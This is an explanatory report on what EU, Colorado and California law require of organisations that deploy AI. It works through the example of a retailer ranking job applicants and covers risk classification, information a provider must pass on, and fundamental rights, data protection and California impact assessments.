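# Deployers' duties to mitigate AI risk: what the law requires, how companies carry it out, and what voluntary commitments add

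## What a deployer is and what a proactive duty asks of it

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system under its own authority in its professional activity. Hospitals that read scans with AI diagnostic software and employers that sort job applications with AI are both deployers. Usually another company built the system. The European Union and some American states have written rules that require deployers to take precautions before anyone comes to harm. Older laws on discrimination, data protection and negligence also apply to deployers.

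### The roles

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines a deployer as any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private non-professional use. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether free or for a fee. American laws usually call the provider a developer. An affected person is someone about whom a system makes or informs a decision, or who is otherwise exposed to its output. The Act does not formally define affected persons, but it applies to those located in the Union, as shown in Eduverse's reprint of its first chapter, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

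Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use these words differently in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They call the organisation that puts a system into use its "user", and keep "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the supply chain that adapts a model to a particular purpose.

One company can hold several of these roles. If a bank buys a tool for scoring loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. Under *Article 25* (European Commission edition), the bank becomes a provider too, with a provider's much heavier obligations, if it puts its own brand on the tool or alters it in a way that the vendor did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that affects the tool's compliance. The bank remains a deployer because it still uses the tool to score its own customers.

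An online shop with a chatbot is also close to the line between deployer and provider. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) treats a company that licenses an existing AI service for its website as a deployer, and a company that builds someone else's model into a product under its own brand as a provider. A shop that licenses its chatbot may be getting it from a firm that did not train the underlying model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT model, and points out that the firm selling such a system may lack full information about the model inside it.

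AI laboratories commonly let their own staff use unreleased models, which makes the laboratories both developers and users. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic made substantial internal use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7. Whether the AI Act covers such use is an open question. Pistillo argues that it does, partly because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". The Act's exemptions for systems built solely for scientific research and for testing before release support the opposite view. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, expressly mentions internal use.

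### Preventing harm and paying for it

A proactive duty requires preventive steps whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas liability after harm requires compensation or a penalty only once harm has occurred. If the law requires employers to test their hiring software, an employer that skips the test breaks the law from the first day it uses the software, even if the software treats every applicant fairly. Under liability alone, that employer would owe nothing until an applicant could show an injury.

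Lawmakers can impose safety duties in advance or rely on lawsuits after harm occurs. The standard account of how to choose between them comes from the economist Steven Shavell. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four deciding factors: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the damage, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run.

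Applicants wronged by hiring software are unlikely to sue, because someone who receives a form rejection has little way of knowing that a program ranked her low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty ranking costs each wronged applicant €5,000 and that one in fifty sues and recovers that amount. The employer's expected liability is €100 per wronged applicant. An employer that considered only this liability would reject a precaution costing €200 per error avoided, even though each error does €5,000 of damage.

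Rules made in advance also have a weakness, because the regulator knows less than the firm about what the firm is doing. A companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation produces the right amount of care on its own and that using both is generally better. Deployers are subject to roughly this combination, since the new preventive duties add to the older liability without replacing it.

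Most preventive duties require certain conduct but do not guarantee a result. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, which are systems in categories such as hiring and credit scoring that carry the Act's heaviest requirements. Reed and colleagues read most of these as duties of care. For instance, a deployer must have monitoring in place but does not have to guarantee that the system will cause no harm. They treat the duty to suspend a system as an exception, because a deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it.

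They also describe an incentive for firms to monitor less, because thorough monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can later use against the firm, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. A duty to monitor reduces that incentive by making the failure to look a breach in itself, but only if somebody checks whether firms are looking.

### Where the obligations come from

A deployer's obligations have three sources. The newest is statutes about AI, which include the EU AI Act and the rules in Colorado and California on automated decision-making technology. Both states use that term for software that processes personal data to make or guide decisions about people.

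General law is older and often broader. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which means the precautions a prudent organisation would take in the circumstances. Discrimination law applies to a hiring decision whether a manager or a program made it. Consumer protection law covers what a shop's chatbot tells customers, and data protection law governs the personal information that goes into a system. EU data protection and consumer law still apply alongside the AI Act, which also lets member states keep rules more favourable to workers, so a firm that complies with the Act may still break another law. Data protection law can be stricter than the Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the organisation in control of the data to achieve certain outcomes and to be able to prove that it has. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which the tax office's scoring system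 marked benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax office argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence.

The remaining source of duties is what a company has agreed to or promised. A purchase contract may require the vendor to hand over test results or cover certain losses. Microsoft, for example, has promised to protect paying customers against copyright suits over material its AI software generates. Such terms move the loss between provider and deployer, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that they allocate nothing to the person harmed. Some companies have also made public safety commitments that no law required, and a regulator or court can hold them to these under certain conditions.

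### Why deployers should carry duties, and why they object

The case for duties on deployers starts from their control over the system's purpose. The same kind of language model can correct grammar or screen patients, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses that contrast to show how far the risks depend on the use. The deployer also knows the setting. A developer can document known biases in its training data, but it probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London. Once the system is running, the deployer sees whom it rejects and who complains, and can quickly switch it off. The legislators reason in *Recital 93*, as published by ai-act-law.eu, that deployers are "best placed" to understand how the system will actually be used and can therefore spot risks that nobody foresaw during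 development.

Deployers object, with some justification, that they are held responsible for systems they cannot inspect. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not know a system's dangers: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers may themselves be unaware of a risk they have created, and some risks appear only when components from different firms start working together. The problem is worse for small deployers, since a shop with twelve employees has no one who could audit a language model and no bargaining power to make the vendor open it to inspection. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies in which developers tend to be the party able to avoid harm at least cost, and the operator's contribution shrinks as systems become more autonomous and the information gap widens. That work concerns catastrophes, which a hiring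 tool is unlikely to cause, but deployers of hiring tools face an information gap too.

Both sides are arguing about who can prevent harm most cheaply, and the law has a well-developed idea for this. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, explains that the aim is to minimise the total cost of accidents, which includes the costs of the injuries, taking precautions against them, spreading losses and administering the system.

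Applied to AI, the test assigns the duties for different risks to different parties. Suppose 200 employers use a ranking tool that marks people down for career gaps. The provider could correct this once for €100,000. If each employer had to find and work around the fault for €5,000, the total would be €1 million, so the provider should bear that duty. Now suppose one employer uses the tool, which was built for office jobs, to fill warehouse posts. A manager there can notice the mismatch in an hour, whereas the provider would have to study 200 workplaces to find it, so that duty belongs with the employer. The figures are invented, but in general it is least expensive for the provider to fix faults in the product and for the deployer to catch faults in how it is used. This partly answers the small shop's objection, since a sensible division of duties does not require the shop to inspect the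 model. The shop needs usable information from the provider, chiefly the instructions for use, which state the system's purpose and proper use.

Making one party responsible for all of the safety work may also lead the other to stop trying. Laufer and colleagues show this in a model with two firms. A general-purpose developer first brings a technology to safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². A specialist then adapts it and raises the level to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². They share revenue of r × b₁, so both earn more revenue from a safer product. If both cost constants are 1, r is 4 and the firms split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer reaches level 1 and the specialist raises it to 2. If a regulator instead requires a level of 1.6 from the specialist alone, the developer can spend nothing, because the specialist must reach 1.6 anyway. The developer's profit rises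 from 3 to 3.2, the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.64, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. Suitable standards on both firms do better in the model. Because the specialist adapts the technology, it is more like a downstream provider than a company using a finished tool, so the result applies only partly to ordinary deployers.

The backfiring effect is also contested. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider serving several competing firms and finds that a minimum safety level increases investment in safety whether it binds the provider or its customers. Without regulation, the provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit of that investment. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, look at an expert, such as a doctor, who relies on AI output that may be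 false. In their model, making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it leads the expert to check the output, and the improvement in accuracy comes from making the developer liable. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking can become unnecessary, which strengthens the case for placing liability on the developer.

These models are theoretical and use no data on how firms behave. Their conclusions about weak rules differ because they make different assumptions about costs and bargaining. In each model, though, the provider needs its own reason to invest in safety. That supports dividing the duties and suggests that the right division may shift as the technology improves.

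### A retailer that ranks job applicants

For example, a retailer might receive 10,000 job applications a year in Germany, Colorado and California and rank them with an AI tool it has bought. The retailer is the deployer, the vendor is the provider, and the applicants are the affected persons. A fault that affected 1% of applicants would affect 100 people a year. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 list tools that rank applicants as an example of high-risk use in the EU, and human involvement does not change that classification, according to a summary by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The resulting duties are due to apply from December 2027. If the retailer instead used a general-purpose chatbot to sift the CVs, it could become a provider itself.

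The retailer first finds out which laws apply to its use of the tool in each of the three places. It then assesses who could lose out, how badly, and whether it should use the tool at all. Before relying on the rankings, it tests the tool on its own applications and vacancies. Once the tool is in use, recruiters review individual decisions, and they have the competence, time and authority to overrule the tool. The retailer tells applicants and staff about the tool, and gives rejected applicants the explanation and route of appeal that the law provides. It keeps the logs, watches the results for errors and unequal treatment, and reports serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities. If the retailer has reason to believe that the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it stops using the tool.

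## Working out which duties apply to a given use

A company has to know where it uses AI before it can work out its duties. The EU AI Act does not separately require deployers to keep an inventory, but every test for whether a law applies depends on facts scattered across departments, such as what a tool produces, whose data it processes and what staff do with the result. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises companies to review how they map and sort their AI uses in light of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

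### The inventory

Purchasing records show which AI tools a company chose to buy, but they miss free ones, such as a chatbot account into which a recruiter pastes CVs. They also miss AI features that vendors add in updates, such as a button in an applicant database that suggests the best matches for a vacancy. A company can look for unapproved tools in its network logs and expense claims, but it also has to ask staff, who will answer more openly if their answers cannot get them into trouble. To catch added features, someone must read the vendors' release notes. The purchase contract can also require a vendor to give notice before it switches on a new AI function.

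One entry per use works better than one per product. A retailer may use the same language model to draft job adverts and to score the people who answer them, and only the scoring is likely to carry heavy duties. Each entry should hold the facts on which the legal tests turn:

- the decision that the tool feeds and the people it concerns, including where they live, since California's privacy law protects residents of the state;
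- the form of the output, because a score or ranking attracts duties that a plain index does not;
- what a person does between the output and the decision, and in how many cases;
- the uses that the vendor's instructions and sales material include or exclude;
- any change the company has made to the tool, and whose name is on it;
- the date on which the vendor first sold that model of the tool in the EU, and the date of its last major redesign.

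Somebody also has to be responsible for each entry and correct it when the use changes. For example, California's rules may start to apply to a tool that ranks job applications if recruiters get busy and stop opening the low-ranked ones.

### The EU test

The AI Act does not cover all software. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A filter that removes applicants without a driving licence, because a manager wrote that rule, does not infer anything, so it falls outside the Act. The Act also bans a few uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces, so the retailer should carefully check any interview software that rates applicants' enthusiasm from their faces.

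Between these extremes, Article 6 sets out which systems are high-risk. A system can qualify if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that must pass an outside assessment under product safety law before sale. Much of the diagnostic software in hospitals qualifies this way. A system can also qualify if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area count, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The employment entry includes targeted job advertising, CV filtering and the evaluation of candidates, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes.

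The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. If it presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the purpose. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service does not keep the product out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use.

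Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system whose role in the decision is minor. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy or finding duplicates;
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter, without changing the outcome for anyone;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, once a person has completed the assessment and with proper human review before anything changes;
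- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or finding the internal rules that apply to a case.

The retailer's ranking tool qualifies for none of these. The European Commission considers that scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that recommending a specific outcome in a case goes beyond preparation. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their ability to perform a task. Ranking job applicants fits that description closely. Because the profiling rule is in the Act itself, the tool would remain high-risk even if the Commission softened its guidelines.

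The profiling rule can also apply to software that a company buys to make hiring more consistent. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for deviations from a firm's past recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. That system profiles the recruiters, so its provider cannot use the exemption for systems that detect decision patterns.

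A vendor also cannot avoid the classification by dividing the work between modules. Suppose one component extracts skills from a CV, another compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the list. If their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission assesses them as a single system. It takes the same approach to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

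Human review does not change the classification either, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so treating that oversight as a reason to call the system low-risk would be circular. In the Commission's view, the reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

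The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a company that departs from it should keep a written record of its reasons.

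The provider decides whether to claim an exemption. If it does, it must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. When a vendor describes a product as exempt, the deployer should ask to see that assessment. If the vendor is wrong, the deployer may be using a high-risk system without the instructions and oversight measures that the Act requires.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

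A company can become a provider under Article 25 by rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can happen without any programming. A retailer's recruiter might give a general-purpose chatbot 300 CVs and ask for the best twenty. If the vendor advertises the chatbot for all kinds of office work, then on the Commission's reading its purpose already includes recruitment, and the retailer remains a deployer. If the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the retailer has given the chatbot a new purpose and may have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to complete a conformity assessment and produce technical documentation for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. It remains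 unclear whether one employee's occasional use is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

In July 2026 the EU rewrote part of Article 25 of the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original provider to give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing where relevant. An original provider that fails to do so can be fined. It has no duty to help, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

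The retailer with the chatbot could therefore take on a provider's duties when the vendor owes it no help. Most companies would do better to forbid staff from using general-purpose tools on applicants unless the vendor allows that use. The risk of accidentally becoming a provider also gives companies a strong reason to search for tools that staff adopted on their own.

### Colorado: material influence

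Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, score or ranking, used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A consequential decision concerns a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to employment, education, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services.

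The duties apply only where the technology serves to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which requires more than assisting with one. If a recruiter reads only the fifty applications at the top of a ranked list, the ranking determines the outcome for everyone below them. If she decides on every application first and then opens the ranking to check for anyone she missed, it has little influence unless she changes a decision. Cases in between are harder, such as when she reads every application in ranked order and reaches the last hundred knowing that the software rated them poorly. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, so a deployer in a regulated industry also needs to check whether an exemption applies.

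The Act requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed proposed rules on 11 August 2026, planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September and accepted comments until at least 26 October. A deployer preparing for January should work from the latest text rather than the August draft.

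### California: replacing the human decision

California regulates a smaller set of tools. Its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act define automated decision-making technology as technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The duties apply when a business uses the technology this way for a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone.

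According to Wilson Elser, the rules apply to a for-profit business operating in California only if it meets at least one of three thresholds: it has annual gross revenue above $25 million (a figure the state adjusts for inflation), trades or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A retailer with 10,000 applicants a year would probably meet the revenue threshold.

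Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on a list of rejections without opening any of them does not meet this standard, even if her manager has authorised her to overrule them all.

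The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, answered objections from both sides in its *FSOR Appendix B*. An earlier draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. Critics of dropping that wording argued that people tend to defer to automated systems, and that companies would escape the rules by adding a minimal human step, as they said employers had already done under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The agency replied that a business cannot certify itself out of the rules, and that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it.

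Business commenters complained that reviewing all "relevant" information might be impossible. The agency answered that the reviewer does not have to analyse all of it. It also refused to exempt search software that recruiters use to narrow a candidate pool, because such software can make a significant decision if no human is involved.

The agency's answer to the critics is only partly convincing. Its test rules out rubber-stamping, but it sets no minimum time per case, and the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet the standard. A company that wants to rely on human involvement should at least be able to show how many cases its reviewers opened, how long they spent on each and how often they disagreed with the software.

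### The ranking tool under the three laws

Suppose the retailer lets the tool invite the 500 highest-ranked of the 10,000 applicants to an interview and reject the rest without human review. In Germany, the tool is high-risk because of its purpose. In Colorado, it materially influences the outcome because nothing else does, and in California it replaces the human decision. All three sets of rules cover this use once they take effect.

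Now suppose a recruiter decides whom to invite and treats the ranking as advice. The answer in Germany stays the same. In Colorado, the law probably applies to the retailer if the ranking determines which applications she reads or how carefully she reads them. In California, her involvement can take the tool outside the rules if she knows what the scores mean, analyses them alongside the application and can depart from them.

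She has to do that for the people she rejects as well as for those she invites. If, hypothetically, 3,000 of the applicants each year are in California and a proper review takes five minutes, she needs 250 hours a year, or about six weeks of full-time work. If she reviews only the top 150 applications, the other 2,850 people are rejected on the software's output alone, and under the wording of the test the retailer has used automated decision-making technology on them. She could review all 3,000 in 25 hours by spending thirty seconds on each, but the retailer would struggle to describe that as analysis.

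In California, unlike in Germany, the retailer can therefore choose between paying for real review of every application and complying with the rules on automated decisions. Avoiding the Californian rules may save little if the company uses one hiring process everywhere, because it will probably need much of the same information about the tool for Germany and Colorado.

Other places draw the line differently again:

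- Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and requires them to give notice of its use.
- Texas has since the same month prohibited deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect does not prove intent by itself.
- Connecticut's privacy law has since July 2026 let residents opt out of profiling for automated decisions with significant effects, though that statute leaves out job applicants' data.
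- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on businesses that develop "high-impact" AI or offer it in their products and services, and hiring is one of the high-impact areas.

### What applies when

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk rules, originally due to apply from August 2026. The legislators' main stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest.

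Law firms give different dates for California because parts of the regulations take effect at different times. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made the regulations as a whole effective on 1 January 2026. According to Fisher Phillips, businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to issue the required notices, and any use that begins on or after that date needs a notice beforehand. According to Morrison Foerster, a business must complete a risk assessment before starting any new processing that presents a significant privacy risk, but has a later deadline for processing that began before 2026.

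| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU: the first eight prohibited practices, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (which the Digital Omnibus reworded in 2026) |
| 1 January 2026 | California: risk assessment before new processing that presents a significant risk |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: most remaining rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 for chatbots and generated content |
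| 2 December 2026 | EU: ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado: SB 26-189. California: rules on automated technology for significant decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools |
| 31 December 2027 | California: deadline for assessing risky processing that began before 2026 |
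| 2 August 2028 | EU: duties for high-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | EU: deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For the retailer, the December 2027 date comes with a large exception. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the system's type and model, not to each copy, so a vendor that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can still sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exception covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the retailer would not owe the Act's high-risk duties for that tool either. The Commission's May draft still gives August 2026 as the cut-off, but the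 regulation legislators adopted in July ties the cut-off to the new dates.

The rule spares companies from having to rebuild products they sold lawfully. It also rewards vendors for launching before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, even where a redesign would make the tool safer. A competitor that launches a better product a week after the deadline bears costs that the older product's vendor avoids. Deployers similarly have a reason to buy the old model and refuse upgrades.

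Several things limit that incentive. A vendor that freezes its design will have an ageing product in a fast-moving market, and large customers can demand compliance by contract even where the Act doesn't require it. German discrimination law and EU data protection law apply to old and new tools alike. Still, the exception could keep many hiring tools outside the Act's high-risk rules for years.

The exception can also end without any action by the deployer. If the vendor replaces the model behind the ranking tool in 2028 and the change counts as significant, the retailer takes on a full set of deployer duties. The retailer should therefore require the vendor to announce any major redesign well in advance, and prepare for the duties before the new version arrives.

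## Assessing the risk and deciding whether to deploy

Once a company knows which laws apply to a tool, it has to find out what could go wrong and decide whether to use the tool. The provider has most of the facts the company needs. The company should ask for them before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another provider.

### What the provider has to pass on

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what they must contain. For a buyer, the most useful items are:

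- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy to expect, the metrics behind that figure and any known circumstances that affect it;
- the situations, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the kind of input data the system needs;
- guidance on interpreting the output, and any features that help explain it;
- the human oversight measures the provider has planned;
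- the maintenance and software updates the system needs, and how to collect its logs.

The list also includes performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". Those figures seem appropriate for any hiring tool, since discrimination is one of the main dangers, but a vendor could interpret the phrase narrowly, so the retailer should ask for them explicitly. It should also ask whose applications the vendor used for testing. A tool that is 90% accurate on the CVs of American software engineers may be much less accurate on the CVs of people applying to work in a German shop.

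Article 13 applies to hiring tools from December 2027, and many older designs may never have to meet it because of the exception for systems already on the market. For those tools, the retailer has to get the same information through the purchase contract.

Colorado's law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, developers must tell deployers about the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, and its known limitations and risks. They must also supply instructions for use, monitoring and human review, along with whatever the deployer needs for its own disclosures to applicants. They must give further notice of material updates, but may protect trade secrets. The firm's list does not mention measured accuracy or results by group, so a retailer that wants those numbers in Colorado has to negotiate for them.

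Many hiring tools run on a general-purpose model from another company. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the model's provider to document the model's capabilities and limits for firms that build it into their own systems. Signatories to the European Commission's voluntary code of practice commit to drawing up this documentation. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

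A retailer that uses a finished ranking tool has not built anything on the model, so the duty to share documentation extends only to its vendor. The retailer can ask the vendor to pass on the parts that matter for hiring. Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, suggests in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* first asking which model a tool runs on, and warns that some tools switch to whichever model is cheapest that week. In that case, last month's test results may be for a different product.

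### When the provider does not answer

A vendor may refuse to answer because the information is confidential or because the vendor never collected it. The retailer can often resolve a confidentiality objection by signing a non-disclosure agreement or accepting a report from an auditor whom both sides trust. If the vendor has never tested the tool on people like the retailer's applicants, the retailer can ask for a trial account and run the test itself.

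*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each safety task to the companies that have the information or ability to do it. Under the profile, deployers should use what the model's provider sends them and request more when they need it. A chain with 10,000 applicants a year can withhold payment until the documents arrive. A small shop lacks that bargaining power, but it can choose a vendor based on what it publishes, or limit the tool to tasks where a mistake would do applicants little harm, such as finding duplicate applications.

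For a high-risk use, the retailer should not buy the tool if the vendor supplies no instructions for use, because the AI Act requires deployers to follow them. It should also not buy if the vendor will not state the tool's purpose or its known limits. It should put its questions in writing with a deadline, partly to have a record of what it tried to find out. But recording that the vendor did not respond does not help the applicants if the retailer buys the tool anyway. Once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

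### The EU fundamental rights impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before a system is used, of who the system could harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services, such as education or health care, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The same requirement applies to any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives banks and insurers as examples. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

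The retailer does not have to do this assessment for its hiring tool, even though the tool is high-risk. It would have to do one if it used AI to judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

The assessment has six parts. A bank that scores loan applicants might complete them as follows:

1. **The process.** The bank describes where the score enters the lending process and what staff do with it.
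2. **The period and frequency of use.** For example, the bank will score every application for the next two years, or about 300 a day.
3. **The people affected.** These include applicants and joint borrowers, and the bank should identify groups that the system may treat differently, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories.
4. **The specific risks of harm.** "Possible discrimination" is too vague to act on. It is more useful to write that recent immigrants may receive lower scores than their ability to repay justifies. The bank must take the provider's instructions into account here.
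5. **Human oversight.** The bank explains who will review the scores and how, following the instructions for use.
6. **The response if a risk materialises.** This covers who is in charge and how customers can complain.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, but must update the information when any of the six parts changes. The deployer must also send the results to the market surveillance authority on an official form. The draft form is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026. The Commission also plans an online version.

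Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks and plan a response, but does not set a level of risk at which they must abandon the system. A bank could report a serious risk, describe its complaint procedure and start scoring applicants, as long as other laws allowed it.

The article does not explain how to rate a risk either. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers that is not official guidance, contains one method. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm would be, how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to repair.

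Mantelero rightly does not combine the ratings into a single number, which could hide a serious risk. Suppose a company scored the four levels from 1 to 4 and gave its tool 1 for privacy, 1 for freedom of expression and 4 for equal treatment. The average would be 2 ("medium"), and someone reading only the average would miss the very high risk of discrimination. According to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, the Catalan data protection authority has released free software that also rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Such a tool could help a small deployer, but someone still has to judge the risks soundly.

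### The data protection impact assessment

The retailer does have to assess its German hiring under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, including when systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people leads to decisions that significantly affect them. This duty already applies, even if the AI Act's dates change.

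The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, analyse whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks to people, and set out the measures planned against those risks. Necessity can be uncomfortable for the retailer to address, because it has to explain why it needs software to rank applicants when a simple filter or two more recruiters might do, and why the tool needs each piece of information it uses. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the two EU assessments, also covers the legal basis for the processing, how long the company keeps the data, and the opinions of the people concerned.

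The AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare the data protection assessment. Since the July 2026 amendments, they can cite or copy relevant parts of that assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, so a bank does not have to describe the same scoring process twice.

If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority can give advice, or restrict or ban the processing.

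### California's assessment, and Colorado's lack of one

The retailer needs a risk assessment if the tool replaces human decisions in California. Even if recruiters genuinely review every application, other processing of applicants' data can still require one.

The business first states the specific purpose of the processing. A generic phrase such as "improving our services" is not enough. It then lists the categories of personal information, how it collects the data, how long it keeps them, roughly how many people they concern and who receives them. For automated decisions, it also explains the tool's logic, including assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. Finally, it describes the benefits, the negative effects on people's privacy and the planned safeguards.

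Finally, the business records whether it will go ahead, who contributed information and who reviewed and approved the assessment. This record, which has no equivalent in the EU's six parts, makes it harder for a company to start using a tool that nobody decided to adopt. Under California's privacy statute, the aim of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. However, the business makes that comparison itself and has an obvious interest in the result.

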